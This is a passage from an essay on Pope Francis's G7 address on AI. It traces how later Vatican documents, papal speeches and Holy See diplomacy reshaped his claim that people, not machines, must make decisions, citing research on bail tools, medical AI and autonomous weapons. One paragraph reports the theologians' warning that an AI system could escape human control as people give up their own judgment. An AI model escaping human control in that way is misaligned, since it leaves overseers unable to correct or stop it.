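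Averages can hide what happens in close cases, though. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, judges changed their decisions even where the predicted risk stayed the same. The recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant.

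Albright suggests that the tool protected judges from blame. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point to the tool if it recommended release, but she takes the blame alone if she went against its advice. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over a violent fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted him to pay $300, while his lawyer asked for a "second chance". The court official called it "a close call" and released him without payment, saying that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". It is hard to tell whether the lawyer's plea or the assessment led to his release.

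Elections have the opposite effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed. The strongest part of the case for human decisions is that people must answer for them, but these judges were thinking about how they would answer to voters. They also owed an answer to the defendants, who presumably did not become more dangerous as the election approached.

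Both studies are more relevant to respect than to results. Francis imagined a machine taking a decision away from a judge, but a judge may be glad to give it up. She still signs the order, so on paper a human has decided. But if she follows the tool because it protects her from blame, she is no longer answering to the prisoner for the decision, as she was supposed to. The law can forbid a program from issuing orders much more easily than it can stop a judge from using one to avoid blame.

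### Diagnosis as a contrast

Doctors also make decisions about people from incomplete evidence, and the best medical AI now does much better than individual doctors on some difficult tests. Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and presented the system in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). MAI-DxO is much more capable than a nine-item checklist. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it uses a simulated panel of experts to choose questions for the patient, then decides which examinations and tests to order and revises its possible diagnoses as the results arrive.

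Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% of the time without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the physicians worked alone, without teams of specialists, and the cases were simulations. The study did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at a Boston hospital.

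If the scores carried over to a real clinic, the system would diagnose 83 out of 100 very hard cases correctly. A physician who replaced its answer with her own in ten cases chosen at random would lower that total to about 78. A patient who cares only about the right diagnosis would want her to keep the system's answer unless she had a good reason to change it.

Diagnosis suits a machine better than a prison decision does. The patient and the doctor both want to know what is wrong, and the answer does not depend on mercy or on what the patient deserves. Doctors can also often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, whereas a court that keeps a man in prison never learns how he would have behaved if released. Choosing a treatment is more like Francis's prison case because it involves the patient's own hopes and fears. The Vatican later made a separate rule about it.

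The medical results therefore weaken the argument from better outcomes wherever a machine is far more accurate than the available people. They barely affect the argument from respect. A patient may still want a doctor to sit down and explain the diagnosis to her, but a doctor can do that without having made the diagnosis.

### Reasons and mercy

If respect is the reason for keeping a human decision, the Utah courts show that requiring one achieves little by itself. In every case, a judge made the decision without meeting the arrested man. She had the charges, a paragraph or two from the police officer, whatever she found in an online search of his criminal history and, in some cases, the PSA. There was no hearing, so neither he nor a lawyer could speak, and he could no more ask the judge for reasons or mercy than he could ask a program. Many bail judges elsewhere also have little contact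 with defendants and must decide on the spot, according to *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*.

The tool may serve the defendant better than a judge in one way. The PSA's printout lists the nine inputs, their values and the events in his record that produced them. If it counts somebody else's conviction, his lawyer can point to the line and have it corrected. A judge who jails people for having an out-of-state address may never say so, and may not know that she does it. But with the tool, the defendant can only correct the record, and can't argue that the ninth input should not count in his case.

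Mercy is harder to replace and harder to study. A merciful judge may agree with the prediction that a prisoner could well reoffend, and still send him home because his mother is dying or because he was nineteen when he committed the crime. If he then reoffends, the studies will count her decision as an error because they measure how well she predicts, even though she was not trying to predict.

The Virginia judges departed from the tool's advice in systematic ways, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges had objectives besides the tool's. Young defendants were among those who received more lenient sentences than the tool advised. Young people reoffend more often, but they are also less to blame and have more time to change. A program that predicts crime will therefore rate a young man as a higher risk, while a judge may reasonably treat his youth as a reason for leniency.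 This is the best support in the research for Francis's view that something is lost when a prediction decides the outcome.

The same judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice would suggest. The discretion that let them show mercy also allowed this unequal treatment. This counts against human decisions on grounds of respect as well as results, because a court fails to respect a defendant when it gives second chances mostly to other people.

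A court could instead let the tool's recommendation release people automatically, but require a judge, a hearing and stated reasons before keeping anyone in prison. In the example, 620 prisoners would go home without waiting, and the judge would have time to hear the other 380 cases properly. This would break Francis's rule as he worded it, because no human would decide those 620 cases individually. It would still protect prisoners better than having a judge spend a few minutes on each of the thousand files, and only a judge could decide to keep someone in prison.

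The victims of the 60 who reoffend would have the most reason to object. They could fairly ask why nobody had looked at the file, and a low risk score would be a poor answer to someone whose house had been burgled. Francis writes only about the prisoner, but his reason for wanting a person to decide applies to victims too. A court that took that reason seriously might release people automatically after minor offences but have a judge read every case in which someone had been hurt.

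## How later Church documents used and changed the claim

Seven months after the summit, the Vatican's doctrinal note *Antiqua et nova* quoted Francis's contrast between choosing and deciding, giving the contrast more authority than a speech can. Since then, Church documents have kept his conclusion for some decisions but changed the reason for it. Francis based his argument on abilities that people have and machines lack. By 2026 his successor, Leo XIV, was basing his mainly on who is accountable for the result, and he named far fewer decisions that people must make themselves.

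### The heart in *Dilexit nos*

Francis returned to the heart in October 2024 in *Dilexit nos*, an encyclical on devotion to the heart of Jesus. The long text is mostly about Scripture, saints and prayer, so it is odd that The Washington Times (2024) presented it as his explanation of why he was sceptical about AI. But the first chapter does help to explain the G7 address. According to *‘Dilexit Nos’* (2024), a summary by the Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, the heart in that chapter means the core of the person, where authentic thoughts and emotions begin, as it did for ancient Greek writers and in the Bible. That makes it even less likely that "in their hearts" meant feeling as opposed to reason.

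One remark in the encyclical is hard to reconcile with the address. In a sentence quoted in National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis in New Encyclical ‘Dilexit Nos’*, Francis writes that algorithms show that "our thoughts and will are much more 'uniform'" than people had supposed. He adds that this makes them easy to predict and manipulate, and that the heart is different. In the full text of the address, he had objected that a program cannot allow for the human capacity to surprise. In the encyclical, he grants that programs can predict much of what people think and want, but says there is still something in a person that they cannot capture. His example is the memory of sealing the edge of a pie with a fork while helping one's mother or grandmother. It is a good example of something private, but it has little to do with deciding, since a judge with many such memories may still sign whatever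 the program recommends.

The remark also makes it harder to explain Francis through Aquinas, who held that choice is an act of the will. If the will is predictable and the heart is not, deciding must involve something more than the will, and Francis does not say what that is.

*Antiqua et nova* came closer to an answer. Paragraph 107 of the Vatican text describes people entering their own heart, where God awaits them and "where they decide their own destiny in the sight of God". The quotation comes from *Gaudium et spes*, two paragraphs before the passage on conscience that Francis cited at the G7. It is the closest match in any of these documents to his phrase about deciding in the heart, and it gives that phrase a definite meaning, that a person settles before God what to make of his life. But nobody could hand that decision to a program, and the decisions Francis was worried about, such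 as whether a prisoner goes home, are mostly about somebody else.

### The contrast becomes a point about responsibility

Two Vatican offices, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, wrote *Antiqua et nova*, which Francis approved on 14 January 2025. It cites the G7 address in at least thirteen footnotes. The contrast between choosing and deciding appears in paragraph 46, which discusses who is responsible for what AI does. The paragraph lists the people who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and then its users. After quoting Francis, it concludes that people who follow an AI system's results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated".

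Francis concluded from the contrast between human decisions and machine choices that people must keep their decisions, while *Antiqua et Nova* concludes that they must answer for the decisions they hand over. Suppose a mayor closes whichever clinic his program ranks first, without looking any further. He has broken Francis's rule. Under paragraph 46 of *Antiqua et Nova*, he must answer for the closure, but the only further advice is not to become "overly dependent" on AI, and he could close one clinic this way without depending on AI.

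The note puts Francis's demand that people always decide in a footnote to paragraph 44. The main text asks that "ultimate responsibility for decisions made using AI" rest with human decision-makers, and that somebody be accountable at every stage. The footnote leaves out the middle of Francis's sentence, where he said the rule holds even when a decision is dramatic and urgent. The drafters may only have wanted to save space, but the shortened quotation fits a rule about responsibility more easily. For example, an engineer can be responsible for an emergency shutdown that a machine ordered in a tenth of a second, too fast for any person to have made the decision.

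*Antiqua et Nova* does not keep to Francis's vocabulary. Paragraph 3 says that AI can "make certain choices autonomously", as he did, but paragraph 30 says that it works by "performing tasks, achieving goals, or making decisions" from data. An early footnote reasonably warns that such terms are figurative. Still, the document describes machines as making decisions only sixteen paragraphs before it quotes Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding, which suggests that little was meant to depend on that distinction.

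The later documents rely instead on an account of moral agency. Paragraph 39 of the Vatican note says that only the human being is a moral agent, who "exercises freedom in his or her decisions and accepts their consequences". It says that only a human being can listen to conscience and discern "with prudence", Aquinas's name for the phronesis Francis had mentioned. This is essentially the reply from answerability, and the note was published well before the mathematical results of 2026 made Francis's own technical argument hard to defend.

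*Antiqua et Nova*'s reasons for saying that a machine cannot be a moral agent are less secure. Paragraph 32 says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves open whether a future system could. A footnote to paragraph 10 rules this out, saying that even a future system that seemed truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". A functionalist would reply that a human mind is functional in nature too, so the footnote assumes what it needs to prove. The document's better argument is that human intelligence grows out of a body, relationships and a personal history. It mentions how much a person can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. Those are real differences in how people acquire judgment, but they do not settle whether something with another history could judge well.

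Sympathetic readers have tended to strengthen the claim. *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary on Ecumenism.net that takes its title from Leo's encyclical, sums up the earlier note with the statement that "no algorithm, however sophisticated, can replace human discernment", leaving out the word "currently".

### What the drafters corrected and moved

*Antiqua et Nova* also corrects part of Francis's account of the technology. He had written that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts". Paragraphs 3 and 8 of the document accept that AI can produce new "artifacts", often as skilfully as people or more so, and can "suggest novel solutions" that its programmers did not foresee. The document cites the G7 address as one of two sources for the point about novel solutions, which gives the address more credit than it deserves.

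*Antiqua et Nova* does the same in paragraph 84, on education. Francis had argued that AI "undermines the educational process itself" because it repackages and reinforces what it finds. The document quotes his conclusion but bases it on a plainer problem, that AI programs give students biased or invented information and students believe it. It does, however, keep one of his weaker claims in paragraph 31, that a "logical-mathematical framework" imposes inherent limits on AI.

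Paragraph 68 takes a line from the part of the address that Francis did not read aloud, his hope that AI might become a "bulwark" against the technocratic paradigm. Francis was speaking about a way of thinking, but the drafters apply the line to jobs, after warning that human labour may lose its economic value and that companies will then cut people as a cost. Two paragraphs later they conclude that AI "should assist, not replace, human judgment". That sounds like Francis's rule, but its purpose here is to protect workers. On this reasoning, an insurer that replaced its claims staff with a program would wrong the staff even if customers got fairer answers, whereas Francis's rule was meant to protect the customers.

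### Treatment, scores and weapons

Paragraph 74 of the Vatican text applies Francis's rule in full to medicine. Decisions about a patient's treatment "must always remain with the human person", and people should "never" delegate them to AI. The verb "remain" matches Francis's Italian, which the official English version of the address translated as "left to". A footnote cites both the address and his 2023 speech to the Minerva Dialogues. The paragraph bases the rule on the accountability of doctors, the dignity of patients and the need for informed consent.

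The rule covers treatment but not diagnosis. In paragraph 72 the drafters welcome AI that helps with diagnosis, so a hospital could use a system like Microsoft's to name the disease, as long as people then choose the treatment. This distinction is sensible because a treatment has to suit the patient's own hopes and fears. In an emergency, diagnosis and treatment are harder to separate. If a system diagnoses bacterial meningitis, the patient needs antibiotics at once, and a doctor who accepts the diagnosis has little left to decide.

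Some devices already treat people without anyone deciding at the time. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm, because no doctor could get there soon enough. It may be too simple to count as AI, but a more sophisticated version would work on the same principle, and "never" would seem to forbid it. A defender could say that the patient and her cardiologist made the decision when they agreed on the implant, but the council that bound itself to the clinic ranking could say much the same. The difference is consent, which paragraph 74 mentions, since nobody asked the people who use the Harbour clinic.

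The next paragraph of *Antiqua et Nova*, which also bears on the clinics, rejects the use of AI to determine who gets treatment "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency". A program that gives savings a weight of 0.7 and missed care 0.3 seems to do this indirectly. The objection would apply even if the mayor studied the ranking carefully before he signed.

The drafters set a weaker rule for programs that score people. Paragraph 94 only repeats Francis's advice from the Minerva speech to be "cautious about delegating judgments to algorithms". So a doctor may never delegate a treatment decision, while a parole board should be cautious about delegating a judgment on a prisoner. It is hard to see why a prescription for blood pressure tablets needs stricter protection than a decision that could keep someone in prison for three years. Most likely the drafters never compared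 the two cases and took the strength of each rule from the speech they were using at that point.

*Antiqua et Nova* is as strict about weapons as Francis and gives better reasons. Paragraph 100 repeats his sentence that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and calls for a ban that starts with more human control. This wording is closer to his Italian than the English version of the address was. The address gave no argument for the ban. Paragraph 100 takes one from his 2024 peace message, that these weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment. Paragraph 99 adds that they make war easier to start and could set off an arms race. These are very different kinds of reason, because engineers could in principle weaken the argument from moral judgment by building a weapon that judged better, but a better weapon might make the arms race worse.

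### The theologians' list

The next document, the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), hardly uses the address. The Commission is a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office. Leo approved the document's publication, but it has less authority than a doctrinal note. Its main subject is transhumanism, the movement to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology, and only a few pages are about AI.

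In paragraph 40 the commission expresses "serious doubts" about automated decisions in sensitive areas: medical care; loans, mortgages and insurance; criminal prosecutions; prisoners' conduct and likelihood of reoffending; military attacks; and police operations. The reference to prisoners recalls Francis's example, though he was talking about home confinement and the commission has shorter sentences in mind. This is a good list of decisions for which somebody could fairly demand a reason, and it leaves out routine ones such as when to switch on the street lights.

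But the commission only expresses a doubt and does not say that a person must decide any of these matters. It worries about unreliable data, the criteria programmers use, and hidden bias or power. A bank that cleaned up its data and published its criteria could claim to have addressed these worries. The commission's citation for the whole list is a message Leo sent in June 2025 to a conference on AI and corporate governance. Its other notes on AI refer to *Antiqua et nova* and to Francis's peace message, and none of them cites the G7 address.

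The International Theological Commission also disagrees with *Antiqua et nova* about who sets an AI system's goals. The commission writes in paragraph 36 that the system manages its development objectives "independently", whereas *Antiqua et nova* had said that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". The difference matters because it is harder to blame a user for the aims of a system that picks its own. Most current evidence supports *Antiqua et nova*. In the experiments on AI research and in the mathematics of 2026, people set the goal and the machines looked for ways to reach it. The commission is also unreliable on future technology. It expects artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all the intellectual work people do, to depend on quantum processors, which have played no part in the progress so far.

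The commission's document is more useful on dependence. In paragraph 38, the commission warns that such a system could escape human control if people have knowingly weakened or given up parts of their own intelligence. Francis had feared that people would be doomed to rely on machines' choices. The commission adds a way this could happen gradually and with people's consent. A court, for example, might lose the ability to judge a prisoner's character after twenty years of relying on machine-generated scores.

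### Responsibility in *Magnifica humanitas*

Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), gives the G7 address a modest place, citing it in note 123 in a list of earlier contributions to the subject. An encyclical outranks a doctrinal note, and the Ecumenism.net commentary *Magnifica Humanitas* describes this as the real advance, because a text with "the full magisterial weight of social teaching" now covers AI. But the extra authority goes to the arguments Leo makes himself, and these do not depend on the difference between choosing and deciding.

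In paragraphs 102 to 105, Leo XIV asks for responsibility that people can trace. For the clinics, this would let a patient who lost her doctor trace the closure from the mayor's signature to the ranking, then to the weights, and then to whoever proposed them. Several people might be answerable, each for a different part. Francis described a simpler case, in which a person decides in his heart. Public offices that use software seldom decide that way, and looking for the one person who decided can produce a scapegoat.

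Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to take the impact, because the operator often gets the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent. She was not writing about the Vatican, but her criticism applies to the statement in *Antiqua et nova* that users are "ultimately responsible". For example, a nurse who follows a hospital's program while looking after thirty patients at night has not really delegated any power. The hospital did that when it bought the program and cut the night staff. Tracing responsibility through the whole chain is fairer to her, as long as investigators do not stop at her part in it.

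Paragraph 107 raises the question of who sets the values a system works by, which fills a gap in Francis's rule. A mayor might study the ranking for a week, visit all three clinics and make a real decision, as Francis asked, but still accept without question the supplier's view of how much a missed appointment matters. Somebody he has never met would then have settled the most important question before he began. Francis touched on this when he called technology an "arrangement of power", but he did not connect it with decision-making. Benanti, his adviser, made that connection a week later when he asked who owns the software.

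Leo XIV keeps the contrast between people and machines. In paragraph 99, which he later quoted in a speech, he writes that AI systems have no experience and no body, do not pass through joy and pain, and do not know "from the inside" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He states this as fact, but because it is a claim about inner life, no theorem or benchmark can refute it, and nothing can confirm it, at least for now. Someone who suspects that AI systems may have experiences will object to this paragraph. Even if that person were right, much of what Leo says about responsibility would hold, because the town still couldn't vote the program out.

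He sets his firmest limit in paragraphs 198 to 200, where he rules out leaving "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines. The word "irreversible" adds a reason for Francis's ban on machines that choose to kill, which is that nobody can undo a death.

Outside war, it is harder to apply the word "irreversible". A court can release a man it should never have jailed, but it cannot give him back the year he lost. The council can reopen the Harbour clinic, but that will not help the woman whose cancer went unnoticed while it was closed. In that sense, nearly every serious decision is partly irreversible, and so are many trivial ones, like shredding an old newspaper. The limit therefore needs a second test of how much the loss matters, which somebody has to judge case by case.

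### The speech of 30 October 2026

Leo XIV returned to the address itself when he spoke to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. He recalled that Francis had told the G7 that AI was both fascinating and fearsome, and that people should never entrust a machine with the choice to take a human life. "Those words remain more timely than ever," he said in Italian (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He was praising the title of the address and its sentence on killing, and did not mention its distinction between choosing and deciding.

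Leo's paraphrase also improves on the original by addressing the rule to people. Francis had said that no machine should ever choose whether to take a life, which is worded as a rule for machines. Leo forbids people to entrust that choice to a machine, a change that the Arabic translators of the address had already made in 2024. The new wording avoids the question of why Francis needed to forbid something that he thought machines could not do.

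The third of Leo's five considerations was that certain decisions must never be delegated. His examples are a person put on a list of suspects and a traveller recorded in a border-control database, both of whom risk becoming mere data. He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain subject to human control that is "effective, informed and responsible".

Requiring that a decision be "never delegated" is stricter than requiring that it be "subject to control". A border agency might let a program add names to a watch list while officials check samples, correct mistakes and switch the program off if it goes wrong. The officials could have effective and informed control without deciding about any particular traveller. Francis asked separately for human decisions and human control, while Leo XIV treats control as though it were enough to keep a decision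 from being delegated. But his examples point to the stricter reading, because a traveller reduced to an entry in a database is no better off when an official checks someone else's entry.

He refers his listeners to paragraphs 198 to 200 of the encyclical for this rule. But a listing is not lethal, and it is not irreversible in the ordinary sense, because an agency can take a name off a list. Either he had always meant those paragraphs to cover more than their wording suggests, or he had widened the rule since May.

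He also strengthens the case from responsibility by opposing rights or legal personality for AI systems, which he says could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". The law has treated companies as persons for centuries, which at least gives injured people somebody to sue. But it has also let shareholders and managers keep their own money when a company went bankrupt, and a program with legal personality might have no money at all. Whether AI systems can suffer is a separate question, and one could want to protect them from cruelty without giving them the right to make contracts.

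Leo's last point, which he considered perhaps the most urgent, was that many of the ethical principles are already known but people lack institutions to apply them, especially international ones. He wanted shared standards, independent supervision and clear ways to hold people accountable, so that others can examine a decision about AI, contest it and obtain a remedy. These proposals partly supply the specific recommendations that Slattery and Vukov had found lacking in the G7 address. He also urged the states due to meet in Geneva that November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

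### From all decisions to irreversible ones

| Text | Decisions covered | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Francis's G7 address, June 2024 | All | Keep the decision |
| *Antiqua et nova*, January 2025 | All those made using AI | Take ultimate responsibility |
| *Antiqua et nova*, on medicine | Treatment of patients | Never delegate the decision |
| *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, March 2026 | Care, credit, insurance, criminal justice, use of force | No rule, but "serious doubts" about automation |
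| *Magnifica humanitas*, May 2026 | Lethal or otherwise irreversible ones | Keep them from machines |
| Leo's speech, October 2026 | Human life, freedom, use of force | Never delegate, and keep effective control |

These positions differ in ordinary cases. If a bank's program turns down a loan and no employee looks at the application, the bank has broken Francis's rule. The theologians would have serious doubts about such a refusal. *Antiqua et nova* would call for somebody at the bank to answer for it and for caution about the data. Leo's two lists do not obviously include this case, since a loan is not a matter of life, freedom or force.

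Francis's rule forbids a court from releasing low-risk prisoners automatically, even if judges decide all the other cases. Leo's wording might allow it, because the judges would have set the threshold, could monitor the results, and would personally decide before keeping anyone locked up. It is arguable whether that counts as effective and informed control over a decision about freedom.

People who see continuity in these texts have a reasonable case. A special ban on delegating the gravest decisions to machines does not permit anyone to delegate the rest. *Antiqua et nova* includes Francis's "always" in a footnote, and Leo has never said that it went too far. It would be wrong to report that the Church now approves of programs that refuse loans on their own.

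The absolute rule has narrowed. Francis applied "always" to decision-making in general. Apart from a footnote that quotes him, the later texts use language that strong only about treatment, killing, irreversible acts, the use of force, and decisions about life and freedom. Tulloch had limited Francis's rule to "important decisions" as early as June 2024, and Leo and the Vatican drafters have begun to specify which decisions are important.

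Later Church documents can fairly be said to have clarified the sentence on weapons, since they gave reasons for it and made plain that it is a rule for people. The drafters who quoted the contrast between choosing and deciding did not clarify it, because they went straight on to responsibility without explaining what a decision is or why a machine's choice falls short of one.

The later documents' new reason for the claim matters more than their narrowing of it, and on the whole it makes the position stronger. Unlike Francis's reason, a rule based on responsibility does not weaken each time machines gain a new ability. It also gives legislators practical measures to use, such as records, audits and liability. Popes and Vatican offices now repeat this part of the teaching most, and the Second Vatican Council treated frequent repetition as a sign of a teaching's weight.

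Francis's "practical evaluation" required somebody to weigh the case of the people affected while it could still make a difference. Of the later formulas, however, only Leo's demand for "informed" control comes close to requiring this. A town could document every step of the Harbour clinic's closure, publish the weights and name the officials who approved them, so that patients knew exactly whom to blame, and still never have listened to those patients before the clinic shut.

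## The speech in Vatican diplomacy after June 2024

Ten weeks after the summit, a Vatican diplomat quoted Francis's distinction between choice and decision to governments negotiating about autonomous weapons. No later Holy See statement to governments seems to have used it. Popes and diplomats mostly kept asking for human control over weapons, as they had before Francis spoke, usually without mentioning the address. By late 2026 several governments were using similar words, but nobody seems to have traced them to the Vatican.

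### What Balestrero quoted in Geneva

The Holy See can speak but not vote at the United Nations in New York. It is a full party, however, to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See there, addressed their expert group on 26 August 2024.

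Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, began with Francis's appeal to ban these weapons and his sentence that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He asked for a binding treaty and, until states agreed on one, an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons. Later he quoted Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding, and then his demand for "proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs".

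He left out Francis's demand that decision-making always stay with people. His quotation stops before it, at "a practical evaluation", and resumes much later in the address, where Francis says that an ethical decision takes account of outcomes, values and duties. He may have thought the demand too broad for a meeting about weapons.

Balestrero brought up the distinction because he wanted states to agree on what "appropriate control" and "human judgement" meant. Both terms were in the chair's working draft of an agreement, and he welcomed them. He offered Francis's passage to help clarify them, but it can't have helped the drafters much, because he quoted the English mistranslation, which blurs the distinction. The drafters also needed answers to practical questions that Francis had not addressed, such as how long an officer must look at a target before approving it.

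Most of Balestrero's policy predated the address. In September 2023, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, asked the General Assembly for a pause on autonomous weapons while states negotiated. Peltz (2023), in *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*, quotes him calling for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". According to Merlo (2024), in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, Balestrero drew on Francis's peace message in Geneva in March 2024 to argue that people must keep control of decisions. The claim in his August statement that no algorithm can replicate moral judgment came from a paper the Holy See had submitted in 2021.

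Even the demand that people make the decisions reached the UN before it reached the G7. In the same 2023 speech, Gallagher quoted Francis as saying it was unacceptable that "the decision about someone's life and future be entrusted to an algorithm" (CathNews, 2023). Francis had said this that January about asylum requests. That wording is more useful to a government than the sentence he gave the G7, because it makes clear whom the decision affects and why it matters to them.

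The sentence on killing also changed as people repeated it. The Catholic Herald (2025), which quotes the same passages of Balestrero's argument, reports him as saying that no machine should "make the decision to take a human life", where Francis had said "choose". The change weakens the rule, because an army could say that its officer made the decision when he launched the weapon.

### Messages to summits

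Francis wrote to two more gatherings of political and business leaders before he died. His message to the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2025 repeated his warning about the technocratic paradigm and asked governments and businesses to be diligent and vigilant about AI. This advice was much milder than anything he had demanded in Puglia.

The next month he wrote to Emmanuel Macron, who was hosting an AI summit in Paris. He reminded Macron that at the G7 he had stressed the urgent need to safeguard human control over the choices AI programs make. Without that control, he wrote, AI was an exciting tool that could show its fearsome side. The letter is the clearest case of Francis himself citing the address to a government, and of the address's three demands he chose the one for human control. About 60 countries signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and the United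 Kingdom refused.

Leo XIV's messages to the AI for Good summits, which the UN organises in Geneva, draw more on *Antiqua et nova* than on the G7 address. In July 2025 he said that AI cannot replicate moral discernment, and that the people who use a system share responsibility for it with those who build and run it. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, signed that message and the July 2026 one on his behalf.

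The 2026 message appealed for dialogue. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* quotes Parolin assuring the summit of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue". He said Leo had written his encyclical partly because of troubling accounts of "the loss of human agency in critical areas". This resembles Francis's fear that people would lose the ability to decide about their own lives, but Parolin mentioned it to explain why Leo had written. In the passages quoted, he did not ask any government to keep decisions in human hands.

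### What the delegates in New York said

The Holy See's mission in New York hardly used the address. In the autumn of 2024, the Holy See told a UN disarmament committee that autonomous weapons must be "controlled solely by humans", who are guided by conscience. This is an odd demand, since a weapon controlled solely by humans isn't autonomous. On weapons, it cited Francis's peace message rather than the G7 address, which was newer and contained a much blunter sentence. In another statement that autumn, on conventional arms, the Holy See urged states not to develop autonomous weapons because they can never be "morally responsible subjects", wording that also comes from the peace message.

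The UN held two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the Holy See among the speakers on humanitarian and ethical considerations, but not on law, security or technology. Ten days later, on 22 May, probably in the Security Council's debate on protecting civilians, the Holy See said that "decisions over life and death" must remain under "meaningful human control". This wording combines the three demands from Puglia by addressing both killing and decision-making and setting human control as the standard.

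Archbishop Gabriele Caccia gave the next two statements, both to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The UN's copy of the first, *Statement by the Holy See* (Caccia, 2025), is dated 17 October 2025. In it the Holy See described weapons without "meaningful human control" as crossing legal, security, humanitarian and above all ethical boundaries. A week later he turned to conventional arms, in a speech that LiCAS News' *Holy See* reported under the headline that machines cannot make decisions over life and death.

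That second speech contains an argument Francis had not used. The Holy See objected to landmines because anyone, including civilians, can set them off by accident, and said that "the same concern" applies to every weapon that works without meaningful human control. A mine has no software and goes off under enough weight, whether a soldier's or a child's, perhaps years after someone buried it. By Francis's definition it still makes a technical choice, since it follows a well-defined criterion. The comparison gives a reason for the ban that doesn't depend on what machines can or can't do, and many governments had already accepted that reason for mines. A manufacturer would answer that its weapon can tell a soldier from a child, and may be right, so the argument is strongest against weapons that can't.

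In 2026 the statements became more frequent and more general. In February, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the Holy See repeated its call for a moratorium and said humanity was at "a critical juncture" (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*, 2026). In July, at a UN dialogue on AI, a Vatican diplomat called for "robust governance" (Catholic Culture, *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*). In September, at the General Assembly, Parolin called for limits on AI (Orendain, *Vatican’s top diplomat pushes 2-state solution, ‘limits’ on AI*, 2026).

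Leo spoke to diplomats at UNESCO that same week. In *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’*, Arocho Esteves (2026) reports his warning that people were setting dignity aside for efficiency and productivity. The warning repeats Francis's complaint about the technocratic paradigm. In October another Vatican diplomat spoke at an event on Leo's encyclical, and Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat* summarized the talk in its headline as saying that AI should not decide our future. Of the year's diplomatic statements, this came closest to the broad rule Francis had given the G7.

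### Leo's speech to people who study government

On 28 August 2026 Leo received members of the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, an organisation for people who study and practise public administration. He told them that one of the serious problems of the day was that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI*.

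Weapons negotiators would have taken "human life" to mean killing. Administrators could also think of pensions, residence permits or a place in a care home, and the quoted passages do not limit the phrase to war. On that reading, Leo was bringing Francis's concern about decisions to the officials who buy and use the programs. However, the report mentions no reference to the G7 address, and Leo's remarks are closer to the line about asylum that Gallagher had quoted in 2023 than to anything Francis said in Puglia.

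Leo described a problem but didn't give the administrators a rule. He asked whether people will be able to control these machines, and he wanted an ethical framework for using them. He also said the tools are concentrated in the hands of large companies "which the State struggles to regulate". Benanti had made much the same point a week after the summit. This makes Francis's rule hard to follow, because a town can hardly keep control of a decision if the only firm that understands the program won't explain it.

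### Which wording travelled

| Date | Speaker and audience | Demand repeated | Cites the G7 address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2024 | Balestrero, Geneva weapons talks | Control over machines' choices; no machine choosing to kill | Yes |
| February 2025 | Francis, Paris AI summit | Control over machines' choices | Yes |
| 22 May 2025 | Holy See, UN in New York | People decide and keep control, on matters of life and death | No |
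| 17 October 2025 | Caccia, First Committee | Control, for weapons | No |
| 24 October 2025 | Caccia, First Committee | People decide, on matters of life and death | No |
| 28 August 2026 | Leo, public administrators | People decide, on matters of "human life" | None reported |

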